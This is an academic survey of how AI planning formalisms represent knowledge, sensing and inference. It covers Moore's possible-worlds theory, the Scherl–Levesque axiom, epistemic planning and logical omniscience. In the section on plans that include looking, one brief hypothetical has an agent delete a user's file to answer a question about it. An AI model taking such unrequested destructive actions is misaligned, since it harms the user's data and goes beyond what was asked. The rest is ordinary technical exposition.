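The properties of knowledge then depend on those of *K*. A course handout from the University at Buffalo (2003) lists the axioms of Moore's first version, from 1977. Under one of them, the real situation is always among the possible ones, so whatever the agent knows is true. Under the others, an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, and an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't.

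Moore extended Hintikka's idea to actions by identifying the possible worlds with the situations of the situation calculus. The same objects can then appear in axioms about what the agent knows and in axioms about what its actions do.

This makes it possible to express that an agent knows what the combination is:

`∃c ∀s' (K(s',s) → combination(sf,s') = c)`

The formula means that a single number *c* is the combination in every situation the agent considers possible. Reversing the order of `∃c` and `∀s'` weakens it to mean only that the safe has some combination in each possible situation, not necessarily the same one. An agent that considers both 34125 and 34111 possible satisfies the weaker formula but not the stronger one.

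Moore's theory also deals with the George IV puzzle, and it needs no special functions for ideas to do so. The expressions "the combination" and "34125" may stand for the same number in the real situation, but they don't in a possible situation where the combination is 34111. We can therefore replace one expression with the other in a statement about the real situation, but not in a statement about what the agent knows, which also depends on the other possible situations. If the agent knows that the combination is 34125, we can make the replacement there too.

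Moore then proposed a general principle to replace separate knowledge preconditions for each kind of action. To use an action to achieve a goal, an agent has to know what action it is. An agent that knows in general how to dial combinations knows what action "dial this combination on this safe" is if it knows which number and which safe the words refer to. The same principle explains why a person has to know a telephone number to make a call, and has to know where a place is to push a block there. In a system like STRIPS, one would have to list "knows the combination", "knows the number" and "knows the location" as unrelated preconditions of three actions.

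The theory also covers how an agent gains knowledge. Moore's main example is litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in alkali. The experimenter sees only the paper's colour and infers the acidity. A STRIPS-like system could list both "knows the colour" and "knows the acidity" as effects of the test. Moore objected that this treats the inference as an observation, and that the programmer rather than the program would then decide what can serve as a test.

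Moore listed what the agent needs to know. It must know that the paper will turn red if and only if the solution is acid. After the test, it must know that it has just performed the test and what colour the paper is. A person who walks into the room and finds a red strip on the table knows the colour, but learns nothing about the solution without knowing where the strip has been. Moore wanted to infer from these facts and general principles about knowledge that the agent knows whether the solution is acid, so that no one would have to write this as an axiom for each test.

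*A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985) later presented the theory to a wider audience. Moore's thesis also outlined a program to carry out deductions like these. Nobody knew how to automate deduction efficiently in the modal logics that philosophers used for knowledge, so he expressed the theory in ordinary first-order logic, with explicit axioms about possible situations. He had not implemented the program, and simulated its deductions by hand.

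### The Scherl–Levesque axiom

Moore's theory did not solve the frame problem for knowledge. Looking at a strip of paper should not make an agent forget a telephone number, but without a general rule, someone has to write a separate axiom for each action and each thing the agent might know. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque found such a rule by treating *K* as a fluent and giving it a successor state axiom of the kind Reiter had introduced. They presented it first in *The Frame Problem and Knowledge-Producing Actions* (1993) and at greater length in *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem* (2003).

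Suppose that the only sensing action, an action whose effect is that the agent learns the value of some fluent, is `look`, which reveals whether the paper is red. If one leaves out the condition that the action must be possible, the axiom is

`K(s*, result(a,s)) ↔ ∃s' ( K(s',s) ∧ s* = result(a,s') ∧ (a = look → (red(s') ↔ red(s))) )`

After an ordinary action *a*, the agent considers possible exactly the situations that result from doing *a* in each situation *s'* it considered possible before. If *a* is `look`, the agent keeps only the results of those situations *s'* that agree with the real situation about whether the paper is red. A second sensing action, such as reading the combination of a safe, requires another clause of the same form.

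For example, an agent might have a fresh strip of litmus paper and know how litmus works, but not know whether the door behind it is open or whether the solution is acid. It therefore considers four situations possible, of which *s1* is the real one.

| Possible situation | Solution | Door | Paper after dipping | Still possible after looking at the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* (real) | acid | open | red | yes |
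| *s2* | acid | closed | red | yes |
| *s3* | alkaline | open | blue | no |
| *s4* | alkaline | closed | blue | no |

Dipping the paper is an ordinary action, so the agent still considers four situations possible afterwards, the successors of the original four. It has just dipped the paper in all of them, so it knows it has done so. It does not know the colour, because the paper is red in two of them and blue in the other two.

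The agent then looks and sees that the paper is red, which rules out the successors of *s3* and *s4*. The solution is acid in both remaining situations, so the agent now knows that it is acid, although the axiom for `look` mentions only the colour. The agent still does not know about the door. Moore's visitor, who found the strip on the table, would also have to consider situations in which the solution is alkaline and the paper is red for another reason. Seeing the red paper does not rule these out, so the visitor does not learn whether the solution is acid.

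Looking changes only what the agent knows. The successor state axioms for the solution, the door and the paper don't list `look` among the actions that change them, so each keeps its value. The agent also doesn't forget. If it turns round and looks at the door (a second sensing action), the only situation left is the successor of *s1*, where the solution is still acid. If it then closes the door, the door is closed in that one remaining situation, and the agent knows this without looking. Its knowledge of a fact changes when it observes something relevant or when an action changes the fact.

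Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot* proves corresponding results for the fluent calculus, a related formalism. There, pure sensing does not change the state of the world. Suppose also that a robot has accurate knowledge of an action's effects and knows that the action is possible. Then, if the action does not affect a certain fact, the robot knows that fact after the action if and only if it knew it before.

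The axiom therefore lets the formalism treat observation much like walking or turning a key. The Advice Taker had a rule that attached the order to observe directly to a goal. An agent with the Scherl–Levesque axiom can instead prove, before it looks, that looking will tell it whether the paper is red, so it can include looking in a plan.

The axiom also assumes that every agent understands every action. Each possible situation develops according to the same laws as the real one, so Moore's requirement that the experimenter know how litmus works is automatically met. Thielscher showed why this assumption is too strong, using an example in which two robots stand in front of a closed door, next to a button that opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. Blindie knows what the button does but cannot sense the door, so it never knows whether to press the button. Dumbie can see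 that the door is closed but doesn't know that the button affects it. The Scherl–Levesque axiom can describe Blindie but not Dumbie. Thielscher wrote separate axioms for what an action does and for what the robot knows about its effects, which together can describe both robots.

### Avoiding the list of possible situations

Applying the possible-worlds account literally takes a lot of computation. Petrick and Levesque (2002) point out in *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories* that with *n* facts that can each be true or false, an agent may have to check up to 2<sup>n</sup> situations to determine whether it knows something. With twenty facts, that is more than a million situations.

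In 2000, Robert Demolombe and Maria del Pilar Pozos Parra proposed an alternative that does without possible situations. For each fluent, such as whether the paper is red, their method adds two more fluents, "the agent knows that the paper is red" and "the agent knows that the paper is not red". Each new fluent has its own successor state axiom, so reasoning about knowledge becomes no harder than reasoning about ordinary change. Petrick and Levesque proved that, for a restricted class of axioms, this method and the Scherl–Levesque axiom imply that the agent knows the same individual facts after any sequence of actions.

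Under this restriction, the additional fluents in the litmus test can record that the agent knows the colour or the acidity, but not that it knows the paper is red if and only if the solution is acid. The agent could then learn the acidity only if someone wrote that result into the effects of looking, which is what Moore objected to in STRIPS.

Another way to avoid the list keeps the full account of knowledge but works backward to the initial situation. Claßen and Lakemeyer (2006), in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Programs using ES*, use a version of the situation calculus in which one can prove the following. The agent knows *P* after a sensing action if and only if one of these holds:

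- The sensor returns "yes", and the agent knew beforehand that if it returned "yes", *P* would hold after the action.
- The sensor returns "no", and the agent knew beforehand that if it returned "no", *P* would hold after the action.

In the example, the agent knows after looking that the solution is acid because the paper was red and the agent already knew that if the paper was red, the solution was acid. Repeating this step backward through each earlier action, as in Reiter's regression, leads to a question about what the agent knew at the start, which an ordinary theorem prover can answer from the initial facts.

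The result also shows that much of the learning is inference. The agent already knows an "if … then" sentence, observes that its condition holds, and has to draw the conclusion. On the possible-worlds account it does so instantly, because the account assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

### Plans that include looking

If one of the two doors has a window, the agent in front of them can plan to look through it, then go through door 1 if the treasure is behind door 1 and through door 2 otherwise. It can execute this plan because it will know where the treasure is by the time it has to choose a door.

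*Disarming a Bomb* gives a similar plan by the planner Cassandra. One of two packages contains a bomb, and in the plan the agent X-rays the packages, decides which one contains the bomb, and dunks it. The agent could also follow a fail-safe plan of dunking both packages, which doesn't require finding out where the bomb is. The monkey has no such plan, because opening both boxes would set off the bomb. Whether an agent needs an observation depends on whether one course of action works in all the situations it considers possible.

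A programmer can also leave the observations to the agent. In *How to Execute a Conditional?*, Scherl, Lespérance and colleagues added this to Golog. In their example, an agent has to make an omelette from three good eggs when some of its eggs may be bad. It has a small bowl and a large one, and it can tell whether an egg is bad only after breaking it into a bowl. The program has the agent pick up an egg, break it into the small bowl, and throw it out if it is bad or pour it into the large bowl otherwise, repeating this until the large bowl holds three eggs.

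The program doesn't specify how the agent finds out whether the egg is bad. Before the test, the interpreter inserts the goal of knowing whether it is, and searches for actions that would achieve it. The agent can inspect the bowl, which may require good light, or sniff it, which may require not having a cold. The interpreter doesn't need to insert a goal for the other test, whether there are already three eggs in the large bowl, because the agent can deduce the answer from what it has done.

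To achieve a goal of this kind, the agent has to reach a later situation in which it knows whether something was true in an earlier one. This allows some surprising plans. Suppose that a user asks whether the file `paper.tex` contains the word "theorem", and the agent knows that it does if and only if the file `paper.tex*` does. The agent may then delete `paper.tex` and check the other file. This answers the question, but the user may not have wanted the file deleted. Scherl and colleagues require only that the agent be able to recover the earlier answer. They accept that some applications should also forbid the agent to change the fact it is investigating, although this may rule out every plan.

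Claßen and Lakemeyer let the programmer refer explicitly to the agent's knowledge. In their example, a robot knows that a box is in room 1 or room 2, but not which. Roughly, its program has it look in room 1 if it doesn't know where the box is but knows that it would know after looking there. If the robot doesn't see the box in room 1, it infers that the box is in room 2. Reiter's earlier version of such programs could test what the agent currently knew, but not what it would know later.

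### Knowing how to carry out a plan

All these examples assume a notion of being able to execute a plan, which Lespérance and colleagues defined. Their definition depends on how much the agent thinks while it acts. Suppose the plan is to look through the window, choose a door, go through it, and be at the treasure. An agent that looks ahead will choose the right door, but a simpler agent that picks arbitrarily wherever the plan leaves a choice may end up with the monster. The simpler agent "knows how" to execute a plan only if it will succeed whatever it picks. This stricter notion is useful for delegation, because instructions that meet it don't depend on the judgement of the agent following them, and that agent doesn't have to know in advance that they will work.

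Lespérance and colleagues defined the ability to reach a goal using functions that assign an action to every situation. An agent can achieve a goal if there is such a function and the agent knows that following it will lead to a situation in which it knows that the goal holds. The agent must also know, at every step, which action the function prescribes.

They tested the definition on an agent that wants to cut down a tree. The tree will fall after some finite number of chops, but the agent does not know how many. Intuitively, if the agent can sense whether the tree has fallen, it can bring the tree down by alternately sensing and chopping until it falls. Their definition implies this, and also implies that the agent cannot achieve the goal without sensing the tree, since it would never know that it had finished.

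A simpler definition gets this case wrong. It counts an agent as able to achieve a goal in zero steps if the agent knows that the goal already holds, and in *k* + 1 steps if the agent knows of an action after which it will be able to achieve the goal in *k* steps. In each situation the agent considers possible, some finite number of chops is enough to fell the tree, but these numbers have no upper limit, so the agent knows of no number that will be enough. The definition therefore counts the agent as unable to fell the tree in *k* steps, whatever *k* is.

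Loops had also caused trouble for earlier theories. An agent told to repeat an action forever always knows what to do next, but it can never complete the program. Lespérance and colleagues found that neither Moore's axioms nor Leora Morgenstern's rule out that the agent knows how to execute such a program.

Their definition makes finding a plan trivial if a plan is any program that the agent knows how to execute and that reaches the goal. Consider the program "while you do not know that the goal holds, do some action". An agent with perfect lookahead knows how to execute this program whenever it can achieve the goal, so this one program is a plan for every achievable goal. The agent still has to work out which actions to take, but it does so while executing the program. A useful theory of planning therefore has to restrict how much the agent may reason during execution.

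Levesque went to the opposite extreme in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (1996). His executor does not reason about fluents or remember earlier sensing results. A plan consists of actions, loops and branches, and each branch depends only on the result of the sensing action immediately before it. Any agent can execute any such plan, so the planner does not have to check separately whether the executor will know enough. Fangzhen Lin and Levesque later proved that this simple language can express a plan for every effectively achievable goal. The planner has to do all the reasoning in advance, though, which may be hard.

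### Unreliable sensors and false beliefs

The Scherl–Levesque axiom assumes that sensors are never wrong. If the litmus paper looks red, the agent rules out every situation in which it is blue. Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Levesque dropped this assumption in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (1999). They gave each possible situation a weight, and defined the agent's degree of belief in a statement as the share of the total weight belonging to situations where it is true. When a sensor gives a reading, the agent multiplies each situation's weight by the likelihood of getting that reading in that situation.

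Suppose the four situations in the litmus example start with a weight of 1/4 each, and the agent misreads the colour one time in ten. If it reads "red", it multiplies the weights of the two acid situations by 0.9 and those of the two alkaline situations by 0.1. Its belief that the solution is acid rises from 50% to 90%. If it looks again, reads "red" again, and the errors are independent, its belief rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. With a perfect sensor the factors would be 1 and 0, so the agent would again keep some situations and delete the others.

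Weights don't help an agent that has wrongly ruled out the truth. Suppose the agent is certain the solution is alkaline, so it considers only *s3* and *s4* possible, but the real situation is *s1*. It dips the paper, looks and sees red. Neither of its possible situations agrees with the real one, so the axiom removes both. The agent now "knows" everything, including contradictions, because any statement is true in all members of an empty set.

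Moore and Reiter avoided the problem by assuming that the agent's knowledge is always true. Claßen and Lakemeyer allow false beliefs, but under their definition an agent whose observation contradicts one of them also ends up believing everything. In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (2000), Steven Shapiro and colleagues instead ranked the possible situations by plausibility. An agent believes what is true in the most plausible situations that it has not yet ruled out. In the example, the agent regards *s3* and *s4* as the most plausible but does not rule out *s1* and *s2*. When it sees the red paper, it rules out *s3* and *s4*. The most plausible situations left are then *s1* and *s2*, so the agent comes to believe that the solution is acid.

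This lets an agent recover from a mistake without contradiction, provided it had not ruled out the real situation altogether. Someone still has to supply the ranking, which determines what the agent believes after a surprise. If *s2* ranks above *s1*, the agent will also conclude that the door is closed, even though the litmus paper is no evidence of that.

### When a program can find out whether a plan exists

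Epistemic planning is planning in which the goals, or the conditions and effects of actions, concern what agents know. A planning problem is decidable if some program can always determine in finite time whether a plan exists. Epistemic planning is decidable for one agent and a fixed, finite number of facts that are either true or false. The agent's state of knowledge is a set of possible situations, and there are only finitely many such sets, so a planner can search them all in finite time. With two facts, there are four situations and 15 non-empty sets.

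Just five facts give 32 situations and more than four billion sets of them. Jussi Rintanen showed in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) that, in the worst case, the time needed to decide whether a plan exists grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in *Epistemic Planning for Single- and Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) that the problem is undecidable in general when there are several agents. Anne may know where the key is, Bill may know that she knows, Anne may not know that he knows this, and so on. Two states can differ only at the hundredth level of such a chain, so the number of states to search is no longer finite, even if the only fact in question is where the key is. Bolander and Andersen used these states to represent the steps of an arbitrary computation. A program that could always determine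 whether a plan exists could then also determine whether any given computation halts, which is impossible. Guillaume Aucher and Bolander showed in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013) that the problem remains undecidable even if actions change only what agents know.

Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable again. One is to let the preconditions of actions mention only the outside world, not what anyone knows. This rules out actions such as telling Bill a secret only if Anne doesn't know it. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023), by Alessandro Burigana and colleagues, instead restricts the logic of knowledge by adding the principle that if Anne knows that Bill knows something, then Bill knows that Anne knows it. The principle limits how far the agents' views of each other can diverge, but it is often false, as when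 Anne has watched Bill read a letter without his noticing her.

In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024), Bolander, Burigana and Marco Montali describe a planner that considers chains of knowledge about knowledge only up to a fixed length. If it finds no plan within that limit, it raises the limit and tries again. The search ends for any given limit, but each additional level can add a further exponential to the time it takes. Because the unrestricted problem is undecidable, no general rule can determine when the planner should stop raising the limit and conclude that there is no plan.

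## Why inference is hard to treat as an action

The axiom for `look` lets an agent prove in advance that it will learn something by looking at the litmus paper. On the possible-worlds account of knowledge, the agent already knows everything it could infer, so a similar axiom for an action `infer` would have no new knowledge to describe and could not help the agent plan its own reasoning.

### The argument from logical omniscience

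Take an agent that knows P, and suppose that Q follows from P. The argument then runs:

1. To know P is for P to be true in every situation the agent considers possible.
2. If Q follows from P, then Q is true in every situation where P is true.
3. So Q is true in every situation the agent considers possible, which means that the agent already knows Q.
4. So an act of inferring Q would change nothing about what the agent knows.
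5. A planner includes an action because the goal or a later step needs one of its effects. Since inferring Q has no such effect, no planner has a reason to include it.

The argument uses only the meaning of "follows from" and the usual definition of knowledge in epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge and belief). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the same definition. The argument doesn't depend on how long the proof from P to Q is, or on whether anyone has ever found it.

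However, an agent always knows which action it has just performed, so inferring Q would teach it that it has just inferred something. Plans rarely need this information.

Andrew Haas, in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge* (1983), objected that a planner built on this account would see "no point in planning to do inferences", because the theory covers beliefs but not the reasoning that creates them. An agent's beliefs may have infinitely many consequences, but at any time it has drawn only finitely many. A theory that omits this reasoning cannot distinguish easy conclusions from those that take years. In one of Haas's examples, some students believe the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. The axiom implies that every set can be well-ordered, meaning that one can arrange its members so that every non-empty subset has a first member. A teacher who used the possible-worlds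 account to reason about the students would conclude that they believed every set can be well-ordered as soon as they had learned the axioms of set theory.

Observation escapes the argument because it rules situations out. When the agent in the litmus example looked at the paper, it stopped considering the two situations in which the solution was alkaline. Suppose that someone gives `infer` a clause of the same form as the one for `look`:

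`a = infer → (acid(s') ↔ acid(s))`

After `infer`, the agent keeps only the situations that agree with the real one about whether the solution is acid. If it has already looked at the paper, the solution is acid in both remaining situations, so `infer` removes neither and has no effect. If it performs `infer` before looking, the clause removes the two alkaline situations, and the agent learns that the solution is acid. But it had no premises from which to deduce this, so the action would be a second sensor that detects acidity directly.

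Haas contrasted observing and inferring differently. In his view, perception can safely be automatic because its input is a physical event. If someone blows a bugle in your ear, you notice whether you want to or not. Inference takes beliefs as input and produces more beliefs, which can serve as input again, so an agent that inferred automatically and without limit might never stop. Introspection could also continue forever, since an agent that believes snow is white could then believe that it believes this, and so on. Haas concluded that people infer and introspect on purpose, as far as the problem at hand requires. If he is right, inference is a more natural candidate for planning than perception, although on the possible-worlds account only perception has an effect.

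### A large number and a chess position

Haas tested Moore's theory with arithmetic. Suppose you know that Mary's telephone number is six times thirty-one squared. This is 5766 in every situation, so on Moore's theory you know what her number is and how to call her. But you have to do the multiplication first, which may be hard without pencil and paper.

Factoring makes the gap wider. Suppose that the combination of a safe is the larger prime factor of 8051, and that an agent knows this and the rules of arithmetic. The factors are 83 and 97 in every situation, so 97 is the combination in every situation the agent considers possible. By Moore's definition, the agent knows the combination and can open the safe at once. A real agent would first have to spend some minutes dividing. If the number were the product of two suitably chosen primes of several hundred digits each, no publicly known method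 would find them within a lifetime on existing computers, but the agent would still know the combination by Moore's definition.

The agent in this example would know the factors even without the rules of arithmetic. An agent that has learned nothing considers every situation possible, and 83 times 97 is 8051 in all of them, so it knows the factors too. One could add situations in which multiplication works differently, but an agent that has learned the rules would exclude them and would again know the factors.

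If the planner has to supply the actual digits of the combination, it has to factor the number while making the plan. The plan then contains only the step "dial 97", and no sentence in it refers to the factoring. The planner therefore cannot compare factoring with an alternative, such as asking the safe's owner for the combination.

A chess player who knows the rules and sees the board has all the information needed to determine whether a move forces a win. The same moves win in every situation the player considers possible, so on the possible-worlds account the player already knows the winning move if there is one. The same reasoning applies to the opening position. Because chess is a finite game, either one side can force a win from the start or both can force at least a draw. Nobody has worked out which, but on this account everyone who has learned the rules knows the answer.

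The account works well for a poker player who glimpses an opponent's hand and so rules out every other hand the opponent might have held. A chess player can already see the whole board, so looking again doesn't help. Thinking does help the player, even though it doesn't rule out any situation.

### Hintikka and the scandal of deduction

Hintikka, whose account of knowledge Moore had adapted, found the same difficulty in philosophers' views of logic. C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and in 1973 Hintikka called this difficulty the "scandal of deduction". *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) quotes his version of the problem, in which a clever first-year student learns that deductive reasoning is "tautological" and asks in what sense it can then give us new information. Hintikka thought it obvious that it does so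 in some sense, since logic and mathematics would otherwise have no point.

The scandal arises from a way of measuring information that Rudolf Carnap and Bar-Hillel, later the Advice Taker's critic, had worked out in 1953. The more possibilities a sentence rules out, the more information it carries. If Pr(P) is the probability of P, its information in bits is

`INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P)`

In the litmus example, suppose the four situations are equally probable. The paper is red in two of them, so "the paper is red" has a probability of 1/2, and the agent gains one bit by seeing that it is red. The probability that the solution is acid is then 1, so the agent gains no information by inferring that it is acid.

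The same holds for every valid deduction, because the conclusion rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out. D'Agostino (2017) connects this with a paradox of Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. An inference is invalid if its premises do not contain the conclusion, and useless if the conclusion is no different from the premises, so it seems that no inference can be both valid and useful. The same dilemma arose with the clause for `infer`.

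In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel accepted that a theorem adds nothing to the axioms. He held that it is at most "psychologically new", because we were not aware the axioms contained it. Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection what follows from what. A truth table is such a notation for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It has one row for every way of making the basic sentences true or false, and an inference is valid if the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are true.

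Hintikka objected that no general procedure can determine whether a sentence follows from others in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic. Nobody can therefore always calculate how much information a first-order sentence carries in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's sense. He considered such a measure "well-nigh absurd", because a concept of information should let us review what we know and what we don't.

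He therefore distinguished two kinds of information. Depth information is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's kind, which deduction never increases. Surface information is always computable, and deduction can increase it. Roughly, it is measured over descriptions of the world that relate only a limited number of individuals to each other. Some of these descriptions contain contradictions that show up only when more individuals are brought in, and until then they count as open possibilities. A deduction that brings in the extra individuals can rule them out, much as a proof in geometry may need a line that is not in the original figure.

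This would give an agent a reason to make inferences, because it could rule out contradictory descriptions that it still counts as possible. But Hintikka's proposal covers too few inferences. D'Agostino and Floridi point out that it doesn't apply to propositional logic, or to the part of first-order logic that deals only with properties of single things, not relations. For propositional sentences the two kinds of information coincide, so Hintikka regarded inferences between them as trivial. A truth table can always check such an inference, but with 100 basic sentences it has about 10<sup>30</sup> rows, and most computer scientists believe that no method is fast in all cases.

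Hintikka's proposal gives the wrong result for factoring. One can write the statement that two numbers multiply to 8051 as a propositional sentence about their binary digits, so under the proposal an agent that worked out the factors from this sentence would gain no information. The same is true in principle of the chess position, since a finite game has only finitely many continuations.

D'Agostino and Floridi keep Hintikka's idea of degrees of information but measure them by virtual information, their term for information that the premises don't contain and that the reasoner supposes temporarily. For example, say you know that the key is in the drawer or in the coat, that if it is in the drawer it is in the house, and that if it is in the coat it is in the house. To conclude that it is in the house, you suppose that it is in the drawer, then suppose instead that it is in the coat, and find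 that the conclusion holds either way. Inferences that need no such supposition count as uninformative, and the others are deeper the more suppositions you have to nest. For any fixed depth, a computer can check what follows in a manageable time, and every valid inference of propositional logic can be made at some depth. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) propose an extension of this approach to first-order logic.

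An agent that automatically knew only the shallowest consequences of its beliefs could have a reason to plan an argument by cases. But it would still know all of those consequences at once, however many there were, so inferring one of them could not appear in a plan as an action with an effect.

### Is omniscience a harmless idealisation?

Moore knew that people do not draw every conclusion they could. In his thesis he proposed to treat the principle that people draw all such conclusions as a plausible implication, accepted in each case unless there is information to the contrary. He then treated it as an ordinary implication, because his examples involved only everyday reasoning that any intelligent agent would manage.

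The possible-worlds account assumes that inference takes no time or effort. This is reasonable for the litmus test, because nobody plans the step from "the paper is red" to "the solution is acid", and the step takes no noticeable time compared with dipping the paper. An idealisation is harmless when what it leaves out is small compared with what one wants to calculate. An astronomer can ignore friction when calculating a planet's orbit, but an engineer designing brakes can't. A theory of planning one's own inferences can't ignore the time and effort of inferring, because those are what it has to account for.

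Moore's exception for information to the contrary doesn't help either. In his first version, as the University at Buffalo handout presents it, an axiom defines knowledge as truth in every possible situation. This axiom contradicts the statement that a student knows the premises but has not yet seen the conclusion. To allow for such a student, one has to weaken the definition.

Another defence is that the account describes implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from what an agent believes, whether or not the agent has worked it out. In this sense the chess player does believe that the winning move wins. Hempel similarly held that the axioms of mathematics already contain the theorems. But an agent can't act on a belief it holds only implicitly. Haas's robot dials a number by finding the button marked with each digit, so it needs the digits and can't use the expression "six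 times thirty-one squared". An explicit belief is one that the agent holds in a form it can use. The defence therefore makes the account correct as a theory of implicit belief, but irrelevant to the planner's question of how to turn an implicit belief into an explicit one.

If belief means explicit belief, the argument fails because the agent need not already believe the conclusion. McCarthy avoided the argument this way in his abstract *Mental Situation Calculus*, where he allowed for an agent that does not believe everything it could infer. He noted that one could then describe in detail when the agent should make inferences. *Acting in Service of Inference*, which describes an agent architecture, also presents reasoning as a sequence of actions, each of which gives the agent a new belief.

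Avoiding omniscience is harder if one keeps possible situations. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) argues that two responses by Hintikka fail. An amended version of a third response, by the logician Max Cresswell, can avoid some unwelcome consequences, but according to Jago it becomes a theory on which knowledge consists of sentences. Defenders of possible worlds have often criticized theories of that kind.

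### Foreseeing one's own conclusions

Even if inferring changes what an agent believes, the agent has to know what an action will do before it can choose it. It can know, while a safe is still shut, that turning the key will open it. But to know that a certain inference will produce the belief that P, it apparently has to know that P follows from things it already believes. Once it knows this, it is only a trivial step away from believing P, so it has done the work of the inference in order to decide whether to make it.

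Observations do not raise this puzzle. An agent that plans to look at litmus paper foresees that it will know whether the paper is red, without foreseeing that it will see red.

One can reply that inference works like this too. A person who does not know the product of six and thirty-one squared can still know that multiplying them will reveal it. Haas did not discuss the puzzle in these terms, but his theory contains most of what the reply needs. In it, an agent starts its theorem prover with a `prove` instruction that contains a pattern instead of a conclusion. To find out Bill's telephone number, the agent uses the pattern "Bill's number is *n*", where *n* must be an Arabic numeral. The agent can thus specify the form of the answer without knowing the answer.

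Haas also showed how to predict that such a search can succeed. Suppose a robot knows that John knows Mary's number, and that John knows Bill has the same number. The robot itself does not know the number. It introduces a new symbol, *C*, for the numeral in John's mind, and reasons like this:

- Mary's number is *C*.
- Bill's number is Mary's number.
- So Bill's number is *C*.

Haas proved that replacing a symbol like *C* throughout a correct proof with an expression for a particular thing leaves the proof correct. So whatever Mary's number is, John's beliefs imply a sentence that gives Bill's number as a numeral. The robot can conclude that John can work out Bill's number, even though the robot can't work it out itself.

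This prediction is about another person, but as Moore had remarked, an agent that plans has to reason about its own later beliefs in much the same way. If the robot intends to look up Mary's number, it can predict that it will then be able to infer Bill's. It can make this prediction because it does not yet know one of the premises, Mary's actual number, when it makes the plan.

Haas's method does not suffice for the multiplication example, where no premise is missing. To predict that John will find a proof, the robot first finds one itself, then assumes that John's theorem prover will be as successful as its own and take no longer. If the robot predicts its own multiplication in the same way, by carrying it out, it has the product before it finishes the plan.

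People avoid this by relying on the general fact that long multiplication, applied to any two numerals, produces the numeral for their product. Anyone who has learned the method can know this without having multiplied the two numbers in question. None of Haas's worked examples uses such a fact, but an agent that knew it could plan to multiply and then dial the result.

The reply is therefore correct for procedures that come with a guarantee. An agent can factor 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order. The square root of 8051 is just under 90, so at most 24 divisions will either produce a factor or show that there is none. The agent can foresee this without knowing that it will succeed at 83. For a number several hundred digits long, the same guarantee holds but is useless because the divisions would take far too long.

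An agent searching for a proof often has no guarantee of finding one. If P does not follow from the agent's beliefs, its theorem prover may run forever. The agent can foresee only that it will have tried to prove P, so its plan needs a time limit and a further step in case the attempt fails. Haas's theory would support a plan with such a branch, because his agents know whether an instruction has returned a value. But he named the lack of a formal theory of planning as the theory's major shortcoming, so he could describe what an inference would produce but not show how an agent would choose to make it.

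The reply also works only if the argument from logical omniscience can be answered. On the possible-worlds account, a person about to multiply already knows the product, so the calculation will not reveal it. A description of what the calculation achieves has to distinguish the expression "six times thirty-one squared" from the numeral "5766", although both stand for the same number.

Treating inferences as actions leads to three further difficulties. If an agent can form sentences about its own sentences, it may be able to form one that amounts to "this sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction. Inferring also takes time, and the world may change before the agent reaches its conclusion. Finally, if the agent has to infer which inference to make next, it seems to need another inference to choose that one, and so on without end.

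## Beliefs as stored sentences, and the paradoxes of self-reference

"Mary's number is 5766" and "Mary's number is six times thirty-one squared" are true in the same situations, but they are different sentences. The syntactic theory of belief builds on this difference by holding that an agent believes P if it has stored a sentence that expresses P. A theory about the agent then needs a name for the stored sentence, usually the sentence itself in quotation marks. Haas found versions of the idea in the work of the philosophers David Kaplan, Jerry Fodor and William Lycan, and credited McCarthy with first advocating it in artificial intelligence, in 1979.

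On this theory, an inference changes something. Suppose that the agent in the litmus example has stored three sentences and applies modus ponens to the first two:

| Store before the inference | Store after the inference |
|---|---|
| `red(paper)` | `red(paper)` |
| `red(paper) → acid(solution)` | `red(paper) → acid(solution)` |
| `closed(door)` | `closed(door)` |
| | `acid(solution)` |

The two stores are true in exactly the same situations, so on the possible-worlds account nothing has happened. On the syntactic theory, the agent did not believe that the solution was acid, and now it does. In the situation calculus, one could describe the change by a law of the same form as the one about the safe:

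`stored(x,s) ∧ stored(if(x,y),s) → stored(y, result(infer(x,y),s))`

Here *x* and *y* stand for sentences, and `if(x,y)` stands for the sentence formed by joining them with an arrow. If the agent has stored *x* and "if *x* then *y*", then after the inference it has also stored *y*. A planner with this law can have a reason to include an inference in a plan, because a later step, such as choosing a bottle for the solution, may require the agent to have stored `acid(solution)`.

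Critics such as Levesque have objected that the theory draws too many distinctions between beliefs. An agent could believe "*p* or *q*" without believing "*q* or *p*", or believe that tadpoles swim without believing that pollywogs do, although these seem to be the same thought in different words. Haas's version partly avoids this because his robot believes a sentence if a standard retrieval program can find it in constant time, even if the robot has not stored it in that form. Such a program could ignore the order of *p* and *q*, but treating "tadpole" and "pollywog" alike would require assuming that every agent knows the two words mean the same.

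### Quoting a sentence with a gap in it

Plain quotation marks cannot express that John knows what Mary's number is. A first attempt would be

`∃n know(John, "number(Mary) = n")`

But everything between the quotation marks belongs to a name, and this name stands for one fixed string of symbols, which ends in the letter *n*. The `∃n` outside has nothing to act on. Haas therefore quoted each symbol separately, by putting a mark in front of it, and left *n* unmarked:

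`∃n (numeral(n) ∧ know(John, 'number('Mary) '= n))`

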